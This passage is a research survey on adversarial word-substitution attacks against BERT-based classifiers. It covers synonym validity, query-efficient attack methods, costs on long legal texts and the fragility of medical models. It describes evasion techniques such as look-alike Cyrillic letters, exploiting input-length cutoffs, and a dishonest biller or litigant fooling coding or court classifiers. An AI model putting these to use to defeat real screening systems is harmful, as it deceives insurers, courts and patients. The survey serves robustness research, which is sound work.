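Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, used a field's own words for a different reason, to make altered texts look natural. They objected to attacks that turned "the performances are immaculate", from a film review, into "the finances are immaculate". To get better substitutes, they alternated between training BERT to fill gaps in texts from a related collection and training it to represent a sentence as similar to a version with synonyms and different from a version with antonyms. The attack then tried BERT's top 20 suggestions for each important word.

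Zhang and colleagues' attack beat four earlier attacks in nearly every test, with a success rate about 3 percentage points higher on average. But training on related texts alone barely changed the success rate. Against a BERT classifier of film reviews, the attack succeeded 56.4% of the time when its word suggestions came from a BERT model without extra training. Gap-filling training on other reviews raised this to 56.7%, and the same training on unrelated text raised it to 57.1%. Training on related texts did improve the naturalness score, from 0.164 to 0.181. Film reviews use ordinary English that BERT was already trained on, so an attacker might gain much more from this extra training in law or medicine, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

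In their experiment, as in the toy model, the attacker succeeded less often when the suggestions were narrower, even though there were still 20 of them. When the researchers trained BERT on both exercises at once, its suggestions for "performances" narrowed to words like "performance", "role" and "award". The attack succeeded 60.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the alternating version, but its score for preserved meaning was higher (0.848 against 0.792).

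Replacing a word with another from the same field can change the meaning. Zhang and colleagues replaced "performances" with "script", which gives "the script are immaculate". The phrase is still about films, but it praises the writer instead of the actors. By the same standard, "defendant" would be a suitable replacement for "plaintiff" in a court judgment.

### How many of the substitutes are synonyms?

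In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) examined 4,140 news items that the PWWS attack had altered to fool a BERT classifier. Of the 26,600 words replaced, only about 20% were replaced with a synonym in the right sense, and 75.4% with a synonym of a different sense of the word. Most of the rest were replaced with other forms of the same word. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits, but WordNet also offers "urge", which belongs to a different sense of "recommend".

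Replacing words with synonyms may be more likely to change the meaning of specialist text than of general text, since many specialist terms also have an everyday sense. In contract law, "consideration" is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise, but in everyday English it can mean "thoughtfulness". An attack that ignores the difference could change "The promise lacked consideration" to "The promise lacked thoughtfulness", which loses the legal meaning.

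For words that TextFooler had replaced in news items, Chiang and Lee also collected 30 candidate replacements from each of the other sources and sorted them into types. The table gives the average number of each type.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Form of the same word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
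| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

These figures probably understate the share of acceptable replacements somewhat. Chiang and Lee counted a word as a synonym only if WordNet listed it, and they did not ask people to judge the "anything else" group, which could include some acceptable replacements. Even so, most candidates in a typical set are clearly not synonyms.

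The filters are supposed to remove bad word substitutions, but they miss many of them. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with random common words, the sentence similarity score mostly stayed above 0.80, and attacks often set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. Antonyms scored about as well as synonyms. The word vectors separated synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but were not much better than guessing at telling a word's right sense from its other senses.

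In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of reviews. The average rating was 3.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In one review, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". They then raised the similarity thresholds until people agreed that the changes preserved meaning, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

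Even that lower figure may be too high. Chiang and Lee found that the stricter attack often just put a verb in the wrong form, which the grammar checker tended to miss. In their test, the checker flagged about one error per sentence when there were actually more than four. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) argue in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that such texts would not get past a human check, so they are no real threat to systems whose inputs people also read. That argument applies to court filings, which a judge reads, but it may not apply to bills, which an insurer's software can process without anyone looking at them.

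### When the correct label changes too

In a film review, replacing a word can damage the meaning without changing the correct label. A review that mentions a "sappy motorbike" is odd, but a reader may still be able to tell whether the critic liked the film. Legal and medical labels, however, often depend on the exact term.

Suppose a classifier sorts case summaries by offence, and one of them reads "The defendant was convicted of robbery." An attacker might replace "robbery" with "theft", since the two are near-synonyms in everyday English. But robbery is theft with force or the threat of it, so the altered sentence reports a different offence. If the classifier changes its label from robbery to theft, the attack is counted as a success even though the new label is correct.

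The same can happen when a classifier assigns diagnosis codes and an attack changes "ankle sprain" to "ankle strain". Many people use the two words interchangeably, but to a doctor a sprain is a ligament injury and a strain is a muscle or tendon injury, and the American coding system has separate codes for them. A biller who wrote "strain" for a sprain would be lying to the insurer about the diagnosis, and software that assigned the strain code would be classifying the text correctly.

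Cases like these inflate the attack success rate, and the correction is simple if an expert has checked the altered texts:

valid success rate = reported success rate × share of successes in which the correct label stayed the same

If an attack flips 60 of a classifier's 100 correct answers, but its edits also change the correct label in 24 of those cases, the valid success rate is 36%. Few studies have experts check whether the correct label changed, though the BBAEG study did collect expert ratings.

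The error also probably differs between the two models being compared. If an attack replaces "sprain" with "strain", a general model that has not learned to distinguish them will keep its old label and be scored as robust, while a specialised model that has will change its label and be scored as fooled. An unchecked comparison could therefore make the specialised model look more fragile because it is better at distinguishing the field's terms.

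### How bad can it get where every word matters?

Nobody seems to have measured this share across a range of legal and medical attacks, but a competition on fact-checking, where a single changed year can make a true claim false, gives some idea. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes six teams' attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation. One task was to decide whether a passage from Wikipedia supports a claim. The organisers took 100 successful examples from each team, all against an adversarially trained classifier, and had at least two people judge whether each example kept its original meaning.

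The last column below is the product of the two before it. The flip rates cover all texts, including any the classifier already got wrong, so they are only roughly comparable with attack success rates.

| Team | Main kind of change | Labels flipped | Meaning kept, of those | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | words | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | words | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| Palöri | words | 100% | 14% | 14% |
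| TurQUaz | split words, look-alike letters | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| MMU_NLP | words, look-alike letters | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | look-alike letters | 50% | 99% | 50% |

OpenFact and TextTrojaners came first and second in the competition's automatic ranking, which averaged over all tasks, and SINAI came last. The human check nearly reversed that order. One example in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) replaces "professional athlete" with "professional maid". *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that 63% of TextTrojaners' examples changed the meaning and 30% made no sense. It attributes this to the attack's tendency to delete words and to the masked language model, whose suggestions only have to fit the context and can even be antonyms of the original word.

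The organisers chose fact-checking for the human check because small changes in wording matter so much in that task, so these figures are worse than one should expect for text in general. The initial judges also agreed only moderately with one another. A similar check would reject fewer adversarial examples for a classifier that sorts court judgments into broad areas of law, since most single words don't affect the area. For a model that extracts a deadline or a dose, it might reject nearly as many as it did for fact-checking.

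The bottom rows of the table also show how an attacker can get around the shortage of synonyms. If an attacker replaces the "o" in "estoppel" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, a lawyer sees the same word, but the tokenizer receives a different string. Software that converts look-alike letters back to ordinary ones before classification would undo this change, but it would not undo a switch from "robbery" to "theft".

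## How do attacks save queries, and are they cheaper on legal and medical text?

An attack queries the classifier to choose which words to change and to test substitutes for them. Several methods reduce the number of queries needed for one or both steps. The reported reductions range from nothing to 99%, depending largely on which older attack is used for comparison. Researchers tested the main methods on reviews, news and other general text, so it is only an inference that specialised classifiers take few queries to fool. A shortage of substitutes would reduce the number of queries needed, but the length of court judgments and hospital notes would increase it.

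### Choosing words and trying substitutes

For an attack such as TextFooler, the total is roughly:

queries = 1 + words in the text + (words tried × substitutes per word)

The 1 is the query for the unaltered text, and the next term is the number of queries for the deletion ranking. The number of ranking queries therefore depends on the length of the text, while the number needed to try each word depends on how many candidate substitutes remain after filtering. In the invented clinical note, ranking took eight of the 15 queries and substitutes took six.

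Real attacks usually use more queries to test substitutes than to rank words. TextFooler used 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 on news articles of about 885 words. Ranking takes about one query per word, which leaves roughly 145 queries for substitutes in the reviews and 3,500 in the articles. Ranking therefore took about an eighth of the queries for the reviews and a fifth for the articles. A ranking method that needed no queries would have saved no more than those shares, unless it also put the words in a better order.

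### Grouping similar substitutes

Deleting a word shows how much the classifier depends on it, but not whether any available substitute would change the label. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, score each word on both the classifier's dependence on it and the effect of its substitutes.

Their attack first runs the text through an attention model, a separate network that weights each word by importance. The attacker owns this model, so this step uses no queries. An outsider wouldn't have the target's training data, so the researchers trained the attention model on restaurant reviews when the target classified film reviews, and the other way round.

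The attack then makes one altered text for each substitute of each word, and a sentence encoder turns each one into a vector. To save queries, the attack groups the texts by locality-sensitive hashing. It draws five random directions and records, for each direction, whether a text's vector points with it (1) or against it (0). Every text gets a five-digit code such as 10110, and texts with similar vectors usually get the same code. The attack submits one text per code. If 50 substitutes for a word fall into six groups, scoring the word takes six queries instead of 50.

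The word's final score is its attention weight multiplied by the largest fall in probability from any group. The attack goes through the words in order of this score and tries every substitute for each one, as TextFooler does.

Maheshwary and colleagues report that their attack used 75% fewer queries on average than four earlier attacks, with a success rate less than two percentage points lower. The reduction in queries varied widely. The table shows their results against BERT on IMDB, a set of film reviews averaging 215 words.

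| Earlier attack | Its queries | Queries with hashing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 81,351 | 737 | 99% |
| Genetic | 7,945 | 379 | 95% |
| PWWS | 1,584 | 563 | 64% |
| TextFooler | 1,130 | 750 | 34% |

The new attack's query count varies from 379 to 750 because it used the same candidate sets and filters as each older attack it was compared with. TextFooler already used fairly few queries, so the 34% reduction relative to it is a better guide to what an attacker would gain today than the 75% figure. On pairs of short sentences, the new attack used only 12% fewer queries than TextFooler.

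Even with hashing, longer texts take more queries, since every word that has a substitute still needs at least one. Hashing mainly helps attacks such as PWWS, which try every synonym of every word before setting the order in which to replace words.

Ranking may also matter less than the number of queries it uses suggests. Maheshwary and colleagues used PWWS's candidate sets but changed the words in random order, which needs no ranking. This took 508 queries, compared with 563 for the full method, and still succeeded on 90.5% of reviews, compared with 96.4%. But it changed 13.3% of the words instead of 7.5%. A good ranking seems to help more with keeping the changes inconspicuous than with saving queries.

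### Reusing past results

*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the ranking unchanged and reduces the number of queries used to choose substitutes. The attack keeps a table of every substitution it has tried, with the original word, the text's label and the resulting fall in probability. When the same word appears in a later text with the same label, the attack looks up how much each substitute lowered the probability before.

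It sorts the substitutes by their average fall and takes the one 30% of the way down the list as a benchmark. It then tests each of the others against the benchmark and keeps only those that did significantly better, at a lenient significance level of 0.3. A word that isn't in the table yet gets the usual set of up to 50 candidates.

This took 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average over nine combinations of classifier and dataset. The next table gives the results for BERT. Its last column is an estimate that subtracts one ranking query per word from both attacks.

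| Texts | Average words | TextFooler | BufferSearch | Total saving | Saving on substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 145 | 86 | 40% | 47% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 502 | 347 | 31% | 44% |
| IMDB reviews | 215 | 694 | 502 | 28% | 40% |

The saving on substitutes is similar in all three rows, but the total saving shrinks as texts get longer because ranking takes a growing share of the queries. The total saving would probably be smaller still on a court judgment.

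The selective attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.7%, nearly as low as the 11.2% under TextFooler. An attack based on random sampling used far fewer queries, only 125 per review, but left accuracy at 62.8%.

BufferSearch needs many texts, though, because its table starts empty. A litigant with one filing would save almost no queries, while a company that tests hundreds of announcements could save many. The table would also fill faster if specialist texts repeat the same words more often than reviews do. Lv and colleagues found only a slight improvement when they built the table from 10,000 texts instead of 1,000, so the benefit of adding more texts is limited.

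### Splitting the text in half

Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, tried to avoid the long ranking stage. Their attack submits the text once without its first half and once without its second half. It picks the half whose removal lowered the probability more, splits that half in two, and continues until it reaches a single word. Each split takes two queries, so finding one word among *n* takes about:

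queries = 2 × log₂(*n*)

The method can miss the most important word, as the invented clinical note shows. Suppose the drops in probability add up when several words are removed. Removing "The patient reports severe" then lowers the probability of "urgent" by 0.36, and removing "abdominal pain since yesterday" lowers it by 0.37. The attack therefore searches the second half and reaches "pain" after six queries. It misses "severe", which has the largest effect of any word in the sentence, because the other words in the first half have little effect.

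The attack stores the scores of the parts it passed over, so it can return to them to find its next word. Here it finds "severe" after four more queries, for a total of ten queries to find two words. Ranking every word in the sentence by deletion would have taken eight.

The method works better on longer texts. Ghosh and Rusert measured how many queries it took to find words in 1,000 news items and 1,000 film reviews, using ALBERT, another small variant of BERT.

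| Texts | First word | First ten words | Deleting every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 12.5 | 35.9 | 39.5 |
| IMDB | 17.2 | 57.0 | 230.6 |

Halving often finds different words from the deletion ranking. In 583 of the 1,000 film reviews, the deletion ranking's top word was not among the first ten that halving found. This weakens the attack. With at most 15 changed words per review, halving cut the average number of queries against DistilBERT from 305 to 156, but the success rate fell from 62% to 40%. On AG News, halving saved no queries.

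With no limit on changed words, halving used more queries than deletion on IMDB (526 against 407), because an attack that ends up scoring every word must also query the larger parts along the way. Scoring all *n* words by halving takes 2*n* − 2 queries, almost twice as many as deleting each word once.

### Combining splits with a word-by-word search

Belde and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their sentence-level hybrid deletes each sentence in turn and picks the one whose removal lowers the probability most. If that sentence is longer than a tenth of the text, the attack splits it into smaller parts and continues with the most important one. Once the part is short enough, the attack deletes its words one at a time.

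For example, a 216-word review might have 12 sentences of 18 words. The attack uses 12 queries to find the most important sentence, which is short enough to rank word by word with 18 more. It therefore ranks 18 promising words in 30 queries, whereas ranking every word in the review would take 216.

On IMDB reviews, with DistilBERT as the target and no limit on changed words, the results were as follows.

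| Way of choosing words | Queries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 425 | 99% |
| Halving | 484 | 98% |
| Sentence-level hybrid | 362 | 98% |

The hybrid used 25% fewer queries than halving and 15% fewer than the word-by-word search. The 15% figure is more useful because halving used the most queries of the three, so an attacker had no reason to choose it here. The averages cover only successful attacks, which matters little when nearly all attacks succeed.

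The saving also depended on the target model. With the same settings on IMDB, the hybrid used 25% fewer queries than the word-by-word search against GPT-2, about the same number against DeBERTa, and 6% more against Llama 3. On AG News, it used slightly more queries against DistilBERT (164 instead of 153), probably because a 43-word news item has too few sentences to choose between. A version of the hybrid that ignores sentence boundaries used 138.

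These differences are small compared with the differences between whole attacks. Belde and colleagues also ran PWWS and CLARE against DistilBERT on the IMDB reviews. PWWS took 1,498 queries and CLARE took 29,460, about 81 times as many as the hybrid. PWWS changed 5% of the words and CLARE 1%, compared with 9% for the hybrid. An attacker forging a court filing that a judge will read might accept the extra queries in order to change fewer words.

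An attack that uses few queries but often fails can still be worth using if the attacker has many texts. In the same study, halving with at most five changed words averaged only 66 queries per review but succeeded just 17% of the time. That is about 390 queries per success, slightly fewer than the 440 or so for the unlimited word-by-word search. An attacker who needs only a few successes out of many texts could reasonably choose halving, but one with a single document would prefer the word-by-word search, which succeeded 99% of the time.

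### Attacks that skip the ranking

Some attacks learn which words matter while trying substitutes. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) describe one in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*. They fit a statistical model to the results of earlier queries, use it to predict which altered text is most promising, and submit that text next. For long texts, they divide the words into blocks and delete each block once to decide where to start.

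Lee and colleagues' attack can also return to a word and change it again, which a word-by-word attack never does. A text that has 20 words with two substitutes each has 3.5 billion possible versions, and a word-by-word attack can submit at most 41 of them. They report higher success with fewer queries in every experiment. They tested protein sequences, which are specialised data but not specialist writing, as well as text.

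The GAversary attack, from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), uses a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. It starts with a set of altered texts, each with up to five random changes, submits them all to the classifier, and favours those closest to getting the wrong label. It then mixes the changes from pairs of these texts to make new texts, and adds further random changes. For each new change, the attack finds words that fit the surrounding text and keeps the one that moves the prediction furthest. It repeats this process until the label changes or it reaches a set number of rounds.

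GAversary averaged 89 to 133 queries on short film reviews, depending on the classifier, and 204 to 218 on AG News. The table compares it with two other attacks against BERT. Success rates are calculated from the accuracies before and after each attack.

| Attack | Queries, film reviews | Success | Queries, news | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAversary | 133 | 77% | 218 | 23% |
| BAE | 63 | 57% | 123 | 14% |
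| A2T | 18 | 29% | 27 | 13% |

GAversary is the most effective of the three attacks, but it uses the most queries. It also changed the most words, 21% in the film reviews compared with 14% for BAE and 12% for A2T. A black-box attacker can't be expected to match A2T's low query counts, because A2T uses the model's gradients to rank words. GAversary still needs the classifier's scores, and it sometimes replaces one proper noun with another, which in a court case could change who did what.

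### When the attacker sees only labels

The methods above all depend on small changes in the classifier's scores, which hard-label access hides.

Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, got around this by working with sentences. Suppose a classifier labels a five-sentence film review "positive". The attack submits each sentence alone, and the classifier labels three "positive" and two "negative". The attack then joins the two negative sentences and checks whether adding any single positive sentence changes the group's label to "positive". It treats a sentence that does so as the most important. If none does, it tries pairs of positive sentences, then larger groups.

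Saxena's attack ranks the words within those sentences without using queries, by sorting them by part of speech, starting with adjectives. It then counts a substitute as progress if the substitute flips the classifier's label for the whole text, the sentence on its own, or one of the groups. Testing one substitute can therefore take several queries.

This approach lowered the accuracy of every model tested on film reviews by more than 50 points, but it would probably work poorly on legal and medical text. The number of possible sentence groups doubles with each sentence added, so a long judgment could require an extremely large number of queries. Prioritizing adjectives suits film reviews, but the label of a case summary may depend on a noun such as "robbery". A single sentence from a judgment may also not have a sensible label.

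When a classifier gives each text several labels, the attacker must also decide what counts as a success. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, designed an attack for these classifiers and for language models that answer with labels of their own. The attacker submits 50 texts and records the labels, then turns each text and its labels into a vector, sorts the vectors into a few broad groups, and trains a substitute model to predict the group. The attacker can query this substitute without limit, and uses it to alter each text so that the predicted group moves towards the one furthest from the text's meaning, then sends only the finished text to the real classifier.

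After 50 preparation queries, this attack took one query per text and succeeded up to 50.81% of the time. Attacking a single text therefore takes 51 queries, but over 1,000 texts the preparation adds only 0.05 queries per text.

This method would be hard to use against hospital coding. Each note has up to 20 codes, so an attacker with 50 discharge notes would see at most 1,000 of the 17,745 codes in the Taiwanese data. A dishonest biller also wants to change one particular code, and pushing the whole note towards a distant group of diagnoses is a poor way to do that.

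### The cost of a long document

An average AG News item has 43 words, and an average European human rights case has 1,619. The table applies the formulas above to both and to an IMDB review. It leaves out the query for the original text and rounds the number of halvings up to a whole number.

| Text | Words | Ranking by deletion | Finding one word by halving | Scoring every word by halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
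| AG News item | 43 | 43 | 12 | 84 |
| IMDB review | 215 | 215 | 16 | 428 |
| Human rights case | 1,619 | 1,619 | 22 | 3,236 |

The case is 38 times as long as the news item, so ranking its words by deletion takes 38 times as many queries. Finding one word by halving takes less than twice as many. Halving is therefore most useful for long documents, provided that changing a few words is enough to fool the classifier.

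An input limit can reduce the number of queries needed. BERT and most models derived from it accept at most 512 tokens (words or word pieces), and a simple classifier discards everything after that. If a word takes 1.3 tokens on average, the classifier uses only about the first 390 words of the case. An attacker who knows this can rank those words with 390 queries and skip the other 1,200 or so. Otherwise, the attacker could find the cut-off in about 11 queries by removing the end of the text from different points and checking whether the output changes.

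The limit also interferes with halving. When the attacker deletes the first half of the case, the classifier reads 390 words from the second half that it normally wouldn't read. The change in probability then reflects these new words as well as the missing ones. The attacker can avoid this by searching only the part that the classifier reads. Some legal classifiers process a whole case in pieces and combine the results, so for those the search covers all 1,619 words.

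Testing substitutes adds to these query counts. If an attack tries ten words in the human rights case, halving needs at most 170 queries to find them, and the attack then needs more queries to test every substitute for each word.

| Text and way of choosing words | 50 substitutes per word | 2 substitutes per word |
|---|---|---|
| News item, deletion | 543 | 63 |
| Human rights case, deletion | 2,119 | 1,639 |
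| Human rights case, halving | up to 670 | up to 190 |

Cutting the number of substitutes from 50 to two reduces queries by 88% on the news item but only 23% on the case, because ranking the words takes the same number of queries either way. Attacks in a field with few synonyms would therefore need far fewer queries on short texts, such as a contract clause or a line from a clinical note, but not on a full judgment whose words the attacker ranks by deletion.

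Changing ten words may not be enough to fool a classifier on a court judgment. Ghosh and Rusert cite an earlier attack that changed 4.4% of the words in IMDB reviews, about nine or ten words per review. In a human rights case, 4.4% is 71 words, and trying 50 substitutes for each would take 3,550 queries.

A small candidate set can also reduce the number of queries an attack uses by making it fail, as in the toy model. *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) reports this for short film reviews. An attack restricted to a fixed checklist of replacements needed about two queries but fooled five models between 10% and 40% of the time. BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from a masked language model, needed 85 to 135 queries and fooled them 80% to 100% of the time. All the reported rates are multiples of ten, which suggests a very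 small sample, but the difference is large.

### Has anyone tested this on legal or medical text?

Researchers tested the hashing, reuse, halving and hybrid methods on reviews, news items and general sentence pairs, not on legal or medical text. Singh and colleagues say their genetic attack could be useful for security testing in finance, law and medicine, since extra queries matter less when developers attack their own model, but they tested it only on film reviews and news.

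*BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) attacks medical text but has no special way to save queries. It ranks words by deleting each one, as TextFooler does, then tries up to ten suggestions from a masked language model for an ordinary word, or synonyms from a database for a drug or disease. If these fail, it tries misspellings and writing numbers out as words, which adds more queries. Mondal compared attacks by how much they reduced accuracy and what share of words they changed, so the comparison doesn't show whether attacking medical text took few queries.

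The claim that narrow-domain classifiers take few queries to fool is therefore an inference from general text. It is plausible where texts are short, the same terms recur, and the attacker can see probabilities. An attacker with a precomputed list of 50 strong words, or an expert who can guess which terms matter, could also skip the ranking. The claim is much less plausible for long judgments or for systems that return only a decision. The operator of such a system could also block a run of nearly identical submissions, as Vitorino and colleagues suggest, but this wouldn't stop someone who had downloaded a copy of the model.

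Even if attacks on legal or medical text took few queries, specialising the model might not be the cause. Ranking the words in a 1,619-word case by deleting each in turn takes 1,619 queries whether the classifier is a general BERT or LEGAL-BERT, as long as both read the whole text. The model can affect only how many words and substitutes the attacker has to try before the label flips. To measure that effect, researchers would need to run the same attack on the same texts against both models, with the same candidate sets, and count the queries used in failed attacks as well as successful ones.

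## Are medical classifiers easier to fool than general ones?

In the best direct comparison, two of three specialised models were easier to fool than a general BERT, and the third was about as easy. A second general model, RoBERTa, was much harder to fool than any of them. Most other studies of medical text have no general model for comparison. The most similar study that includes one found BioBERT no more fragile than BERT, though on a different kind of task. Medical pre-training may therefore make a classifier somewhat easier to fool, but the evidence is thin, and the choice of general model to start from seems to matter more.

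Nearly all the models in these comparisons date from 2020 or earlier, so the results describe classifiers from that period rather than current language models.

### An attack with a medical dictionary

Mondal made the direct comparison by running the BBAEG attack on six classifiers. Each classifier labels texts by whether they mention an adverse drug event, meaning harm from a medicine. The texts come from two datasets, one of sentences from published case reports and the other of tweets.

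A sentence from one case report describes a 21-year-old who developed rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle, while taking clozapine for schizophrenia. BBAEG finds the drug and disease names and looks up alternative names for them in two medical databases, DrugBank and MeSH. It can then replace "clozapine" with "clozapinum" and "schizophrenia" with "dementia praecox", an obsolete name for the illness. Unlike TextFooler, it can replace a whole multi-word name, so "pulmonary eosinophilia" can become "Loeffler syndrome".

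For any other word, the attack takes suggestions from BERT and filters them much as TextFooler filters its near-synonyms. If the label still hasn't flipped, it tries typos, either moving two letters ("clpazoine") or adding characters at the start or end ("inoclozapine"). If that fails too, it writes numbers as words, as in "twenty-one-year-old".

The medical databases prevent some bad substitutions. BAE, an earlier attack that uses BERT's suggestions for every word, replaced "clozapine" with "hydrochloride", which is part of many drug names but isn't a drug. Substitutions from a general dictionary can be worse. *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* used WordNet to attack chest X-ray reports, and one altered report has the finding "cold-shoulder megacardia". The original was probably "slight cardiomegaly", a slightly enlarged heart. "Megacardia" is a real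 synonym for "cardiomegaly", but "cold-shoulder" matches only the verb "to slight".

Mondal tested the parts of BBAEG separately on two of the classifiers. Moving letters within words lowered accuracy by 38 points on average, and substituting synonyms lowered it by 35. A shortage of synonyms therefore does little to protect against an attacker who is willing to misspell words.

### General and specialised models under the same attacks

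The table gives attack success rates in percent, calculated from Mondal's accuracies before and after each attack. HAN is an older network without BERT's kind of pre-training. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT, but its developers pre-trained it on more text and in larger batches.

| Model | Type | BBAEG, case reports | TextFooler, case reports | BBAEG, tweets | TextFooler, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
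| HAN | general | 63 | 45 | 55 | 59 |
| BERT | general | 36 | 31 | 47 | 37 |
| RoBERTa | general | 19 | 13 | 30 | 20 |
| SciBERT | scientific | 43 | 40 | 55 | 47 |
| BioBERT | biomedical | 48 | 41 | 57 | 41 |
| ClinicalBERT | clinical | 38 | 33 | 43 | 42 |

SciBERT and BioBERT were easier to fool than BERT in all four columns, by 3 to 12 points. They were also easier to fool under BAE, which the table leaves out. ClinicalBERT was slightly easier to fool than BERT in three columns and slightly harder in the fourth. On the case reports, BioBERT was easier to fool even though BBAEG changed fewer of the words, 7% compared with 13% for BERT.

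Whether medical pre-training appears to help or hurt depends on the general model chosen for comparison. On the case reports, BioBERT (48%) looks much easier to fool than RoBERTa (19%) but harder to fool than HAN (63%). BERT is the right control because BioBERT is BERT with further training on biomedical text. It is a less exact control for SciBERT, which started from random weights.

BBAEG may also give BERT a slight advantage because it takes its substitutes for ordinary words from BERT, and a classifier built on BERT may better handle words that BERT predicts. But SciBERT and BioBERT also did worse than BERT under TextFooler, which takes its substitutes from word vectors.

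Mondal gives a single figure for each model, with no repeat runs or margins of error. Fine-tuning the same model twice can give somewhat different classifiers, so the small differences between ClinicalBERT and BERT are weak evidence that one is easier to fool. The larger gaps for SciBERT and BioBERT are more convincing because they recur across attacks and datasets. Still, both datasets involve the same yes-or-no question about drugs, and a classifier that assigns diagnosis codes might behave differently.

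### Did familiar vocabulary make the models fragile?

Mondal argues that SciBERT and BioBERT were more sensitive to small changes because they had already been pre-trained on text containing the datasets' vocabulary. If "vocabulary" means the tokenizer's list of tokens, this can't be right for BioBERT, which uses the same list as BERT but was still easier to fool.

The explanation could instead mean that a model becomes fragile on words that appeared often in its pre-training data. In that case, the extra fragility should shrink on tweets, which were not in the pre-training data of SciBERT or BioBERT. BioBERT's gap to BERT shrank from 11 points on case reports to 3 on tweets under TextFooler, but only from 12 to 10 under BBAEG. SciBERT's gap grew slightly under both attacks. These results give the explanation little support, though the test is imperfect because tweets about medicines still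 contain drug names.

Moradi and Samwald use the same idea to explain the opposite result. Bio-ClinicalBERT had the highest scores after attack on their two clinical-text tasks, and they conclude that pre-training on clinical text made the model less sensitive. Both explanations sound reasonable, but neither paper tested its own by varying how much of a field's text a model was trained on.

### Were the altered texts still correctly labelled?

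The success rates would mean little if the attacks had changed the correct answers. For each combination of attack and dataset, Mondal asked two biomedical experts to label 100 texts altered in attacks on the BERT classifier and to rate how natural they were, from 1 to 5.

| Attack | Original label still correct, case reports | Naturalness | Original label still correct, tweets | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
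| TextFooler | 78% | 3.55 | 85% | 3.78 |
| BAE | 84% | 3.89 | 88% | 3.95 |
| BBAEG | 90% | 4.56 | 94% | 4.23 |

When only texts whose original label was still correct are counted, BBAEG's success rate against BERT on the case reports falls from 36% to 33%, and TextFooler's falls from 31% to 24%. The medical dictionary therefore gives BBAEG a larger advantage over TextFooler than the uncorrected figures suggest.

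Nobody rated the texts that fooled BioBERT, so its 48% rate can't be corrected in the same way. It would fall to BERT's corrected 33% only if experts rejected about a third of the altered texts, compared with a tenth for BERT. That seems unlikely, since BBAEG changed fewer words when it attacked BioBERT. The gap between the two models is probably real for this dataset.

### SciBERT against BioBERT

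SciBERT has its own vocabulary and BioBERT uses BERT's, so researchers have compared them to argue about whether a specialised vocabulary makes a model easier to fool. The most careful comparison, *Breaking BERT* (Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij, 2021), includes BERT as a control. It tests named entity recognition (here, marking the words that name a disease or a chemical) rather than text classification, but its attack is adapted from TextFooler. The attack leaves the name unchanged and replaces the words around it until the model no longer recognises the name.

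They fine-tuned each model three times with different random seeds. The table gives the average percentage of names that each model recognised correctly before the attack but missed completely under it. The reported margins are all below one percentage point.

| Model | Vocabulary | Disease names | Disease and chemical names |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT's | 20.2 | 38.8 |
| BioBERT | BERT's | 20.9 | 37.9 |
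| SciBERT | its own | 26.4 | 45.0 |

BioBERT was no easier to fool than BERT, which conflicts with Mondal's result. SciBERT was easier to fool by 6.2 points on both datasets. Dirkson and colleagues suggest that SciBERT's biomedical vocabulary makes it more vulnerable when ordinary words around a name are replaced with more common English ones.

The training text is another possible cause. BioBERT's training includes all of BERT's general text, whereas SciBERT was trained only on scientific papers. SciBERT may have had too little ordinary English in its training to handle unusual synonyms, such as "salubrious" for "healthy", regardless of its vocabulary. A better test would be to attack the two versions of PubMedBERT that Gu and colleagues trained with different vocabularies.

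The other studies don't agree on whether SciBERT or BioBERT is more fragile. Mondal found BioBERT easier to fool on the case reports under both attacks in the table, but SciBERT easier to fool on tweets under TextFooler. Moradi and Samwald found almost no difference. Character-level changes lowered SciBERT's scores by 21.0 points on average and BioBERT's by 20.9, and word-level changes lowered them by 18.9 and 19.0. So there is no good evidence that a specialised vocabulary generally makes a medical classifier easier to fool.

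In *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) tested two medical versions of BERT on entity recognition and sentence similarity, using typos and synonyms for medical terms as attacks. One version had further training on research abstracts, and the other on abstracts and hospital notes. They expected a broader vocabulary to help the second version, but report that the first resisted the attacks better in most cases.

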